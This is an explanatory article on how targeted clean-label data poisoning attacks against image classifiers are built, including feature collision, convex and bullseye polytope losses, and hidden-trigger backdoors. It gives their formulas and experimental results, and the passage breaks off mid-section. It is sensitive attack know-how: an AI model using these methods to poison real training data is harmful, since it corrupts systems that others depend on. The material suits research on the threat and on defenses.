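# Training objectives for targeted data poisoning attacks on image classifiers

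## What a targeted poisoning attack is and what its loss function has to do

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from a training set of labeled images. Data poisoning means tampering with that training set so that the resulting network makes mistakes. In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker wants the network to assign a particular wrong class to one image chosen in advance, and otherwise to work as usual.

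*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an example that recurs in much of the later literature. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including planes and frogs. The attacker picks a photograph of a plane that the network will receive only after training. The attacker has a copy of this photograph but cannot change the version the network will receive, so they make small changes to some frog photographs in the training set. The changed photographs still look like frogs and keep the label frog. Somebody else trains a network on the whole training set, and if the attack works, that network classifies the unaltered plane as a frog while still recognising other planes.

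The plane photograph is the *target image*, and frog, the class the attacker wants it to receive, is the *adversarial class*. A frog photograph is a *base image* before the attacker changes it and a *poison* afterwards. Base images usually come from the adversarial class (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*), but they need not. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping et al., 2020) also used poisons of one class to make the classifier assign a target image to a different class of the attacker's choosing.

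The the phrase "target class" has two opposite meanings in the literature. Shafahi and colleagues use it for the target image's true class, which is plane in this example, as does *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022). The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses it for the class the attacker wants the image to be assigned, which is frog here.

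### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

The attacker alters part of a training set, and the victim, unaware of the changes, trains a network on it, called the *victim model*. One limit on the attacker is the *poison budget*, the number or share of training images that the attacker may alter. It is usually below 1%, which means fewer than 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues object to stating the budget as a percentage, because success at a fixed percentage depends strongly on the size of the dataset, and papers have used datasets of very different sizes.

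The *perturbation bound*, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A common choice is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. The bound is meant to keep the attack *clean-label*, which means that a person who inspects a poison should still accept its label. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which 48 professional annotators examined the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered pixels and intact labels. Not every attack called clean-label is this hard to spot. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced published methods in their original settings, one turned a cat into something unrecognisable, and another, with a bound of 25.5/255, produced a plane covered in noise.

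The clean-label condition makes the attack difficult. An attacker who could choose labels would add the plane photograph to the training set with the label "frog", and the network would memorise it. Without that option, the attacker has to find images that look like frogs but move the network's weights in much the same way as the mislabelled plane would.

Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows the victim's architecture and the weights of any pretrained network the victim starts from, while a *black-box* attacker does not. Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the training data. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, assume that the attacker knows the architecture but not the random starting weights, the order in which the victim processes the images, or the random crops and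 flips applied to them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, assume that the attacker also knows the clean training set and the training scheme, arguing that a defender should measure the strongest possible threat.

Nearly all of this work also assumes that the attacker has the exact target image, an assumption that matters outside the laboratory. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built poisons with the *Witches' Brew* method from one view of a car and tested the victim on other views of the same car. The attack worked well only when the attacker's viewpoint lay within the range tested. Getting poisons into a training set seems to be less of an obstacle. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that an attacker could have controlled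 0.01% of LAION-400M, a very large web image collection, by buying expired domains that it still indexed. The real incidents that NIST lists involved a chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, so they don't show whether anyone has done this to an image classifier.

### How it differs from related attacks

An attacker makes an adversarial example by altering a test image until a trained network misclassifies it. This requires control over the network's input at test time. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where a person cannot easily wear or hold anything designed to confuse the system. A targeted poisoning attack does not require control over the test image, but it does require access to the training data.

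In a backdoor attack, the attacker must both plant poisons during training and later add a *trigger*, typically a small patch, to any image that the network should misclassify. Han and colleagues use one definition for backdoor and targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants the trained network to assign every input in some set of test inputs to the attacker's chosen class and to treat all other inputs normally. The set contains one unmodified image for a targeted attack and every image that carries the trigger for a backdoor attack. Targeted attacks without a trigger are called *triggerless*.

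Other poisoning attacks aim to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. NIST calls these availability attacks and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals them. A targeted attack that makes the classifier mislabel one image of a plane in a test set of 10,000 images changes measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Shafahi et al., Huang et al. and Xu et al. count an attack as successful only if the classifier assigns the target image to the adversarial class. Any other misclassification counts as a failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of trials that succeed by this definition.

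### The two-level problem

Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th training image and its label, $\Delta_i$ for the attacker's change to that image, $\theta$ for the weights of the network and $F(x,\theta)$ for its output on an image $x$. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly an output fits a label. For a target image $x^t$ and an adversarial class $y^{\text{adv}}$, Geiping and colleagues state the attacker's task as

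$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

where no entry of any $\Delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size and $\Delta_i$ is zero for every image outside the poison budget. The part after "subject to" is ordinary training: the victim looks for weights that fit the poisoned training set. The part before it is the attacker's goal. Among all permitted changes, the attacker looks for those after which the trained network has a low loss on the plane under the label frog. A problem of this shape, with one minimisation inside another, is a bilevel or two-level problem.

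The attacker's pixels affect the outer loss only through the weights that training produces, so an attacker who wants to improve the poisons step by step needs to know how the final weights would respond to a change in each pixel. Researchers have solved this two-level problem directly for simpler models, such as support vector machines and logistic regression. A deep network, however, reaches its weights through a long chain of small updates, about 100,000 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Huang and colleagues. The attacker would have to compute the exact derivative back through all of them, and do so again after every revision of the poisons. Numerical error also accumulates along the chain. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Muñoz-González and others to differentiate through training in this way compromised simple models but failed on deep networks.

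More computing power would not remove the difficulty entirely, because the victim's starting weights and the order of the training images are random and unknown to the attacker. Poisons that were perfect for one training run might do nothing in another, so an exact solution for a single run is not what the attacker needs.

Attackers therefore minimise a *substitute loss*, which they can compute on their own network, called the *surrogate model*. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats methods that do not tackle the two-level problem directly as heuristic approaches to it. Even the attacks that keep the two-level form simulate only a few training steps. A useful substitute loss must take little compute to evaluate, and poisons that score well on it must also give the victim's network a low loss on the target image when that image is labelled with the adversarial class.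 A substitute loss does not guarantee this second property, because an attacker can drive it to zero on the surrogate and the victim's network can still classify the plane correctly.

### Frozen, fine-tuned and newly trained networks

How well a substitute loss approximates the attacker's real goal depends on which parts of the network the victim trains. A classification network has two parts. The *feature extractor* turns an image into a list of numbers called the *feature vector*, and the final classification layer turns that vector into class probabilities.

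Under the first form of *transfer learning*, the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes the extractor and trains only a new classification layer. Training therefore doesn't change a poison's feature vector, and an attacker who knows the pretrained weights can compute that vector exactly. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that classified images as dogs or fish. They placed a single poison close to the target image in feature space and retrained the last layer. Retraining rotated the boundary between the two classes by 23 degrees on average, so that the poison was classified according to its label. This also put the target image on the wrong side of the boundary.

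In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim also starts from pretrained weights but updates all of them, so the network can fit a poison by changing its features as well as its decision boundary. When Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned frog, the boundary barely moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's feature vector returned to the frogs' region of feature space, while the target airplane's stayed with the other airplanes. The target's feature vector moved to the frogs' region only when they used many poisons and blended a faint copy of the target into each one. The boundary again stayed where it was.

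*Training from scratch* begins with random weights, so the attacker has no pretrained feature extractor to design the poisons against, and the poisons have to move the model toward the attacker's goal while it is still learning its features. Yang and colleagues searched for the smallest subset of 500 poisons that was enough for the attack to succeed. It contained about 90% of the poisons in transfer learning and 8% in training from scratch. Their explanation is that a small pixel change can imitate the target image's effect on one layer far more easily than its effect on a whole network.

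Papers do not always use these labels in the usual way. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that several early attacks reported under transfer learning were tested by fine-tuning the network on its own pretraining images, with the poisons mixed in.

### The last-layer gradient

Under all three regimes, a training image affects the weights through the gradient of its loss: at each step the victim subtracts a small multiple of that gradient from the weights. For the classification layer the gradient has a simple form. Let $h$ be the feature vector, written as a column, and $W$ the layer's weight matrix, with one row per class. Leaving out the constant offsets that most networks add, the layer computes a score for each class, $z=Wh$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\log p_y$ for an image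 with label $y$, which equals $-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the labelled class. Each score is linear in its own row of $W$, so the gradient for the whole matrix is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=(p-e_y)\,h^{\top},$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with 1 at the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The factor $p-e_y$ is the *residual*. It is negative at the labelled class and positive at the others, its entries sum to zero, and it shrinks as the network grows confident in the label. It also enters the gradients of all earlier layers, because backpropagation starts from it. An image with a residual of zero has no effect on any weight.

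Yang and colleagues describe the gradient of a linear layer as the feature vector scaled by the residual, which differs from image to image. They also rely on an earlier finding that the gradient at the input to the last layer accounts for most of the variation in gradient size across images. This finding supports using the last layer to estimate how strongly an image affects the network, but it is weaker evidence about the direction in which the image changes the earlier layers' weights.

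Suppose a network classifies images as frog, plane or ship, and outputs their probabilities in that order. It outputs (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) for the target image, a plane, and (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for a base image, a frog. A full distribution like these, as opposed to a single class, is called a *soft label*.

| Image | Label used in the loss | Output $p$ | Residual $p-e_y$ | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
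| Target image | plane (true class) | (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | (0.10, −0.15, 0.05) | 0.16 |
| Target image | frog (adversarial class) | (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | (−0.90, 0.85, 0.05) | 2.30 |
| Base image | frog | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.11 |

The attacker wants the victim's training to lower the 2.30 in the middle row. If the training set contained the plane labelled frog, its residual would do this quickly. The frog base image has a residual that points in almost the same direction (cosine 0.99) but is less than an eighth as long, 0.13 against 1.24. Chen and colleagues observe the same difference in gradients generally, which start small for a correctly labelled image and are large for the mislabelled target.

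Now let the victim take one step of size $\eta$ on the base image, updating the last layer alone. With $r$ for a residual and the subscripts $t$ and $b$ for the target image under the label frog and the base image, the target's loss under the label frog falls by approximately

$$\eta\,(r_t\cdot r_b)\,(h_t\cdot h_b)=0.159\,\eta\,(h_t\cdot h_b).$$

The product of the feature vectors determines how much of the frog's push reaches the plane, and the product of the residuals determines how strong the push is. Clean planes in the training set push the other way, and their feature vectors already resemble $h_t$. The attacker can try to raise either product, but changing the features can also change the residuals, because the network computes $p$ from $h$. If the attacker could give a poisoned frog exactly the plane's feature vector, its output would also become (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). Because its correct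 label is frog, its residual would be (−0.90, 0.85, 0.05), and the product of the residuals would rise from 0.159 to 1.535.

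## Losses that match the target image's features

As the last-layer gradient shows, training on a poisoned frog with the plane's exact feature vector would change the classification layer just as training on the plane mislabelled as a frog would. The classification layer receives only the feature vector, so it gives two images with the same feature vector the same class probabilities, whatever its weights. If the victim's new layer learns to classify the poison as a frog, it will therefore classify the plane as a frog too.

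Feature collision, convex polytope and bullseye polytope are substitute losses that match the target image's features. They compare feature vectors from the surrogate model and do not use labels or class probabilities. The poison's label matters only when the victim trains on the poisoned image.

### Feature collision

Write $h(x)$ for the feature vector of an image $x$. Shafahi and colleagues begin with a base image $x^b$ and look for the poison

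$$x^p=\arg\min_x\ \|h(x)-h(x^t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x^b\|^2.$$

The first term is zero when the poison's feature vector coincides with the target image's. The second grows as the pixels move away from the base image, and $\beta$ balances the two. The algorithm starts at the base image and alternates between a gradient step that shortens the distance in feature space and a step that pulls the pixels back toward the base. This can succeed because a network's features are much more sensitive to some input changes than to others, so a faint pattern of pixel changes can move the feature vector a long way. For a network that has not yet trained on it, the finished poison is an adversarial example, such as an image of a frog that the network classifies as a plane.

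The poison's feature vector does not have to match the target's exactly. After training, the poison lies on the frog side of the decision boundary, at some distance from it. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) points out that if the poison's feature vector is closer to the target's than to the boundary, the target lies on the frog side too.

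In the dogs-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues used InceptionV3, a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. They froze its extractor and trained a new last layer on 900 photographs of each class plus one poison. They repeated this with 1,099 different test photographs as the target image, and every attack succeeded. The poisoned classifiers gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%, while test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. An earlier attack by Koh and Liang, which estimated how the trained model would respond to a change in a training image, had succeeded in 57% of trials on the same task. When Shafahi and colleagues replaced the pixel penalty with a bound of 2/255, the success rate stayed at 100%.

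These conditions favoured the attacker, who had the victim's exact feature extractor. The new layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning. They still reached 100% on 100 target images after adding cats as a third class, but the extra class also added weights.

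The pixel penalty in the original formula discourages large changes but does not rule them out. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) note in *Have You Poisoned My Data?* that the penalty does not guarantee clean-label poisons in practice and that a fixed bound on the change to each pixel is preferable. The polytope attacks use such a bound.

Even with a bound, a collision is a very strict condition, because the loss compares all of the hundreds or thousands of entries in a feature vector. Zhu and colleagues found that the optimiser often met this condition by adding visible parts of the target image to the poison. In one of their examples, the target was a fish and the base images were photographs of hooks. One collision poison showed the fish's tail, and another showed almost the whole fish. They had optimised against several surrogates at once, which multiplies the number of entries that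 must match.

Two networks trained separately on the same images arrange them differently in feature space, so a poison that matches the target's features in the surrogate can lie far from the target in the victim. Even when the attacker knows the extractor, many collisions are incomplete. De Gaspari and colleagues generated 200 collision poisons on a pretrained network and found that a considerable share had no effect on a classifier trained on them. When they compared images by the means and variances of their feature maps at several depths of the network, the poisons were scattered, and some clusters lay far from the images of the target's true class.

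### Convex polytope

Minimising the poisons' distance to the target also does not guarantee that the target receives their label. Zhu and colleagues draw a two-dimensional case in which two poisons are the closest training points to the target, but the best linear boundary still separates them from it. To settle the target's label, they propose that its feature vector should be a weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the poisons' *convex hull*. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle they span, including the edges.

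The proof takes two lines. Let $g(h)=w\cdot h+b$ be the linear function whose sign tells the two sides of a boundary apart, and suppose $g(h_j)>0$ for the feature vector $h_j$ of every poison. Then for any weights $c_j\ge 0$ with $\sum_j c_j=1$,

$$g\Big(\sum_j c_j h_j\Big)=\sum_j c_j\,g(h_j)>0.$$

So every point of the hull is on the poisons' side. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the frog score and each other class's score.

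The converse also holds. Suppose the target's feature vector $h_t$ lies outside the hull, and let $u$ be the hull's closest point to it. The function $(u-h_t)\cdot(z-u)$ is negative at $z=h_t$. It is not negative at any poison, because if it were, a small move from $u$ toward that poison would give a point in the hull closer to $h_t$ than $u$ is. A boundary halfway between $u$ and $h_t$ therefore separates the target from all the poisons. So the hull condition is the weakest condition that determines the target's label for every linear classifier that fits the poisons. An attacker can still succeed without it, since the victim may not learn the separating boundary.

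For $k$ poisons and one surrogate, the loss is

$$\min_{\{x_j^p\},\,\{c_j\}}\ \frac{\big\|h(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^k c_j\,h(x_j^p)\big\|^2}{2\,\|h(x^t)\|^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=1}^k c_j=1,\ \ \|x_j^p-x_j^b\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The last condition is the perturbation bound. Dividing by the target's squared length stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum when the attacker adds up the loss over several surrogates. The algorithm finds the best weights with the poisons fixed, takes one gradient step on the poisons with the weights fixed, and then clips the pixels to the bound.

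A poison no longer has to resemble the target in every feature, so it shows fewer traces of the target. Zhu and colleagues also expected the attack to transfer better to an unknown network. Suppose a mismatch smaller than some radius in the victim's feature space is harmless. The target can then fall within that radius of any point in the polytope's hull, which is a larger region than a collision allows, since a collision requires the target to be within that radius of a poison.

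The main experiment on the convex polytope attack used CIFAR-10, with frogs as the target images and ship as the adversarial class. The researchers pretrained the victims on 4,800 images per class, then trained a new last layer on 500 other images, five of which were poisoned ships. They attacked 50 frogs one at a time on eight victim architectures, two of which were not among the surrogates. Feature collision, extended to several poisons and surrogates for the comparison, never succeeded in more than half the trials on any victim, while convex polytope came close to or exceeded 50% on most of them. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) put convex polytope's average advantage over feature collision at 20 percentage points.

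The comparison supports the looser condition, but the setting favored both attacks. The pixel bound was 25.5/255, about three times the common 8/255, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately trained the victims to overfit the 500 images. The hull argument applies only if the victim fits the poisons. They defend the overfitting by noting that networks often keep improving on new images after they have fitted the training set.

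### Bullseye polytope

The polytope loss is zero as soon as the target touches the poisons' hull, so minimising it moves the poisons no further. For example, in a two-dimensional feature space, suppose the target is at $(3,1)$ and the poisons are at $(2,1)$, $(4,1)$ and $(3,4)$. The target is halfway between the first two poisons, so the weights $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ reproduce it exactly and the polytope loss is 0. But the target is on the triangle's bottom edge. If the victim's extractor places it at $(3,0.9)$ and the poisons at the same points as before, a horizontal boundary at height 0.95 separates it from all of them.

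Aghakhani and colleagues remove the weights from the optimisation and set them all to $1/k$:

$$\min_{\{x_j^p\}}\ \frac{\big\|h(x^t)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k h(x_j^p)\big\|^2}{2\,\|h(x^t)\|^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_j^p-x_j^b\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

This loss is zero only when the target is at the mean of the poisons. In the example, the mean is $(3,2)$. Its squared distance from the target is 1 and the target's squared length is 10, so the loss is $1/(2\cdot 10)=0.05$. The optimiser can lower the loss to 0 by moving all three poisons down by one unit, which puts their mean on the target. The target could then shift by about 0.63 in any direction before leaving the triangle.

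Zhu and colleagues had described feature collision as the special case of their loss with equal weights. Aghakhani and colleagues correct this, and a short calculation shows why. Write $\bar h$ for the mean of the poisons' feature vectors. Then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\|h_j-h_t\|^2=\|\bar h-h_t\|^2+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\|h_j-\bar h\|^2.$$

The left side is the collision loss averaged over the poisons, before dividing by the target's squared length. The first term on the right is what bullseye polytope minimises, and the second measures how spread out the poisons are. Feature collision thus penalises the spread that the polytope attacks allow. In the example the equation reads $11/3=1+8/3$, so most of the collision loss comes from that penalty.

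The picture of a target deep inside a triangle is somewhat misleading in a real feature space. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a space with hundreds. Their hull has no thickness in the remaining directions, and in a victim with a different extractor the target will almost always lie a little off it. A version of the hull argument survives this. Write the target's feature vector in the victim's network as $h_t=\sum_j c_jh_j+e$, where $e$ is the mismatch. Then

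$$g(h_t)=\sum_j c_j\,g(h_j)+w\cdot e,$$

and the target still lands on the poisons' side if the weighted average of their values of $g$ outweighs the error term. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, that average depends on only two poisons, and the attack may fail if the victim misclassifies one of them. Equal weights spread the dependence over all the poisons.

Aghakhani and colleagues found that convex polytope's weights became uneven from the start, even though the algorithm begins with equal ones, because the weight-fitting step gives more weight to whichever poisons are already closest to the target. To test whether the improvement came from making the weights equal or just from fixing them, they also ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed, unequal weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even, especially on architectures not among the surrogates.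 This is the best evidence for the bullseye idea, because the attacks differ only in their weights.

Aghakhani and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which they concede is not a formal proof, suggesting that only the average of the poisons' features matters. Training shuffles the images, so the victim's prediction depends on which poisons are in the set, not on their order. A known theorem shows that any such function of a set can be written as a function of the average of some features of its members. However, these may not be the features that the attacker's surrogate computes.

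The comparison of bullseye polytope with convex polytope used Zhu and colleagues' set-up of frogs and ships. With five poisons and the last layer retrained, bullseye polytope succeeded in 42.5% of trials and convex polytope in 37.25%, after 800 optimisation steps each. With ten poisons, the rates were 57.75% and 51.25%. The gap is modest, but bullseye polytope also skips the weight-fitting step that took up most of convex polytope's running time. Frog and ship was a slightly favourable pair. A refined version of bullseye polytope, which averages the poisons' features over several random variations of each surrogate, succeeded in 47.25% of trials on that pair and in 40.83% across all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. It did worst when the adversarial class was airplane or deer.

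Aghakhani and colleagues then varied the number of poisons.

| Poisons | Poisons that the victim classifies by their label | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.33% | 28.00% |
| 5 | 84.45% | 42.50% |
| 7 | 86.57% | 49.50% |
| 10 | 88.98% | 57.75% |

The success rate doubled between three and ten poisons, but the loss did not generally fall, so the attack improved for a reason that the loss does not measure. When Aghakhani and colleagues looked at failed attacks, they usually found clean frogs in the victim's training set that were close enough to the target to keep it classified as a frog. Often these frogs also caused some of the poisons to be classified as frogs, which is why the middle column stays below 100% and the condition of the hull argument fails for some poisons. More poisons help by outnumbering the clean neighbours. A larger perturbation bound does not have this effect,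 and raising it beyond about 5% of the pixel range did not change the loss or the success rate much.

### What end-to-end training does to a match

The collision and hull arguments suit attacks on a victim who trains only a linear classifier on top of a frozen feature extractor, provided that the attacker knows the extractor and the classifier fits the poisons. In 2026, Han and colleagues still gave the attacker the pretrained extractor when they used feature collision and bullseye polytope as benchmark attacks.

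The attacker matches the poison's features to the target's using the pretrained weights, but if the victim also trains the feature extractor, those weights change at every step and so do the poison's features. This is why the single poisoned frog of Shafahi and colleagues moved back to the other frogs in feature space, away from the target airplane.

One explanation for the frog's return is how the poison was made. The optimiser finds a faint pattern that the early layers respond to as though it belonged to an airplane. When the victim trains on that pattern with the correct label, frog, the early layers stop responding to it this way, so the victim's training works against the attacker's loss. Defenders do this deliberately in adversarial training, where they train a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples to make it more robust.

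*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) describes a similar but broader tendency, in which training pulls every example toward the average feature vector of its labelled class. Its experiments use mislabelled poisons with a trigger. These don't look like their labelled class, so pulling them toward its average teaches the network the association the attacker wants. A clean-label poison does look like its class, so the same pull returns its features to where they would have been without the attack.

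To keep the poisons and target close in feature space, Shafahi and colleagues blended a copy of the target image into each base image at up to 30% opacity before optimising. The blending stops the victim from easily learning to ignore the target's features. They also used 50 poisons made from different base images. In an attack on one airplane, the full method worked, but it failed when they made all the poisons from a single base image, left out the feature collision, or left out the blending. When they tried to get birds classified as dogs, 50 poisons succeeded in about 60% of 30 trials. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% on randomly chosen targets and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

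Feature collision can contribute to an attack when all of the network's layers are trained, but it needed an airplane blended into the poison images, which makes the clean-label condition harder to meet. The airplane was noticeable at 50% opacity. Even at 30%, some of the poisoned frogs looked altered, more so than the poisoned dogs.

Zhu and colleagues tried matching features at several depths of the network instead of blending. When they applied the polytope loss only to the last layer's features, almost every end-to-end attack failed. The success rate was zero on ResNet50, even though that architecture was among the surrogates, and highest on the smaller ResNet18, which was not among them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a network that generalises well learns to distinguish the poisons from the target despite the match. They then summed the polytope loss over the outputs of several successive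 blocks of the network, so that the target had to lie near the poisons' hull at each depth. They reasoned that a classifier using only the early blocks separates the classes less well, which makes a target image more likely to fall outside its own class. The success rate rose above 60% on every architecture among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, which is built quite differently from them, remained very hard to attack.

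Aghakhani and colleagues applied equal weights at several depths in the same way. Averaged over eight victims, bullseye polytope beat convex polytope by 18.25 percentage points, and by 26.75 with the refinement that averages over random variations of the surrogates. This gap is much larger than with a frozen extractor, as expected if equal weights protect against a shifting feature space. But part of it may come from ending the comparison after 1,500 steps to save time, since Zhu and colleagues had allowed convex polytope up to 4,000. In both papers, the victim was fine-tuned on just 500 images at a low learning rate, which changes the extractor only slightly. The results therefore show that matching features at several depths can still work when the features change slightly, but not whether it works when a network learns its features from scratch.

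### Matching an average or a triggered image

Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's feature vector with the average over several photographs of the same object, so that the attack would not depend on the exact target image. They tested this on photographs of 14 cars taken from all sides, with frog as the adversarial class. With a frozen extractor and five poisons in both cases, averaging over five views raised the success rate on views the attacker had not used by more than 16 percentage points, to 49.56%. With end-to-end fine-tuning, the gain was 12 points. Because $g$ is linear, its value at the average of several views is the average of its values at each view. A classifier can therefore put the average on the frog side and some of the views on the other side, so success on about half of the views is compatible with a good match.

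An attacker could also match the average of the target's whole true class. With a frozen extractor, however, the average of the clean training planes lies in their convex hull, so any linear classifier that labels all of them correctly also labels a poison at their average as a plane. The victim therefore cannot fit the poison's label without misclassifying at least one clean plane. A single target image avoids this conflict if its feature vector lies outside the hull of the clean training images of its class, which is more likely for an unusual image than for a typical one. A class average may still serve as a rough direction in which to move the poisons, but matching it exactly makes the attack less likely to succeed.

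Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor attack. They start with a source image, from the class they want the network to misclassify, and paste the trigger onto it to get $\tilde s$. The poison is then a slightly altered image of the adversarial class whose features match those of $\tilde s$:

$$\min_{x^p}\ \|h(x^p)-h(\tilde s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x^p-x^b\|_\infty<\epsilon.$$

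Saha and colleagues call the adversarial class the target category. Their formula is the bounded version of feature collision, with a triggered image replacing the target image. The trigger patch never appears in the training set, and a person who inspects the poisons sees no wrong labels. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) later applied the method to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network.

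A backdoor has to work on source images the attacker has never seen, with the trigger anywhere in the picture, so matching a single triggered image would not be enough. At each iteration, Saha and colleagues draw a new batch of source images and paste the trigger onto them at random positions. They pair each poison with a nearby triggered image in feature space, using each triggered image only once, and take one optimisation step to shorten the distances within the pairs. Over many iterations, the poisons spread across the region that triggered images occupy.

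Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, using a frozen AlexNet with a new last layer trained to separate the two classes. They added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the adversarial class. Accuracy on triggered source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. An older attack that pastes a visible trigger into mislabelled images reduced accuracy on triggered images to 42.4% with the same number of poisons, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. With 20 classes, the attack succeeded on 69.3% of triggered images when it targeted one source class, but on only 30.7% when the trigger had to work on images from any class, compared with 5% by chance. They attribute the drop to the variety of the source images, which a small set of poisons cannot cover in feature space.

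This loss also becomes less effective when the victim retrains more of the network. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues matched features at an earlier layer of AlexNet. Accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim trained only the last layer and 64.6% when the victim trained the last three layers from scratch. The attack still had a clear effect in the second case, but the layer where the attacker had matched features stayed frozen.

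## Cross-entropy toward the attacker's chosen class

Feature matching ignores the surrogate's class probabilities. The simplest loss that uses them is cross-entropy toward one class. The attacker picks a class $c$ and changes an image until the surrogate assigns it to that class. If $p_c(x)$ is the surrogate's probability for class $c$ on an image $x$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\log p_c(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

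Minimizing cross-entropy toward a chosen class is also a standard way to make an adversarial example. It takes little compute because the surrogate's weights stay fixed and each step requires only the gradient of one loss with respect to the pixels.

If the optimisation succeeds, the output $p$ is close to the one-hot vector $e_c$. The effect on the victim then depends on the image's training label $y$, because the residual is $p-e_y$. If the label is $c$, the residual is close to zero and the image has almost no effect on training. If the label is any other class, the residual is close to $e_c-e_y$, which has length $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, the maximum possible.

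### When the image already carries the chosen class

In a clean-label attack without a trigger, the poisons are usually labeled with the adversarial class. An attacker who wants a particular plane image classified as a frog might therefore try to make the poisoned frog images more convincing as frogs.

In the running example, suppose the optimiser raises the base image's frog probability from 0.90 to 0.99, so that the output becomes (0.99, 0.008, 0.002). The residual shrinks from (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02) to (−0.01, 0.008, 0.002), and its length falls from 0.130 to 0.013. Its product with the target image's residual also falls to a tenth, from 0.159 to 0.0159. Unless the product of the feature vectors grows tenfold, the poison helps the attacker less than the unaltered frog did. The target image does not appear in the loss, so nothing in the loss makes that product grow. Minimising the loss moves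 the poison's features toward those that the surrogate associates with frogs and away from those it associates with planes, so the poison's resemblance to the target is more likely to fall.

These numbers describe a network that is already trained. A victim network trained from scratch starts with roughly equal probabilities for all classes, so every image has a large residual at first. An image with exaggerated frog features should still become easy to classify sooner than an ordinary frog image, and from then on it has little effect on training.

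Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, describe earlier methods that deliberately lower the loss on an image to remove its influence on training. They tested one of these methods, unlearnable examples, on the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and the resulting network reached 19.85% accuracy, compared with 94.56% after clean training. The method updates the surrogate and the images alternately, so it is not an exact test of the calculation above, but it relies on the same effect.

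### Raising the loss to plant a trigger

If easy images have little effect, an attacker can reverse the sign of the loss and make the images harder. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) did this for a backdoor attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. They first tried simply pasting a small black-and-white pattern onto correctly labelled images of the adversarial class and training a network on them, but this failed. Even when a quarter of the class carried the pattern, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network could already recognise the images from their content, so it could classify them without learning the pattern.

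Turner and colleagues therefore changed each base image before adding the trigger:

$$x^{\text{hard}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x^b\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x',\theta_s),\,y\big),$$

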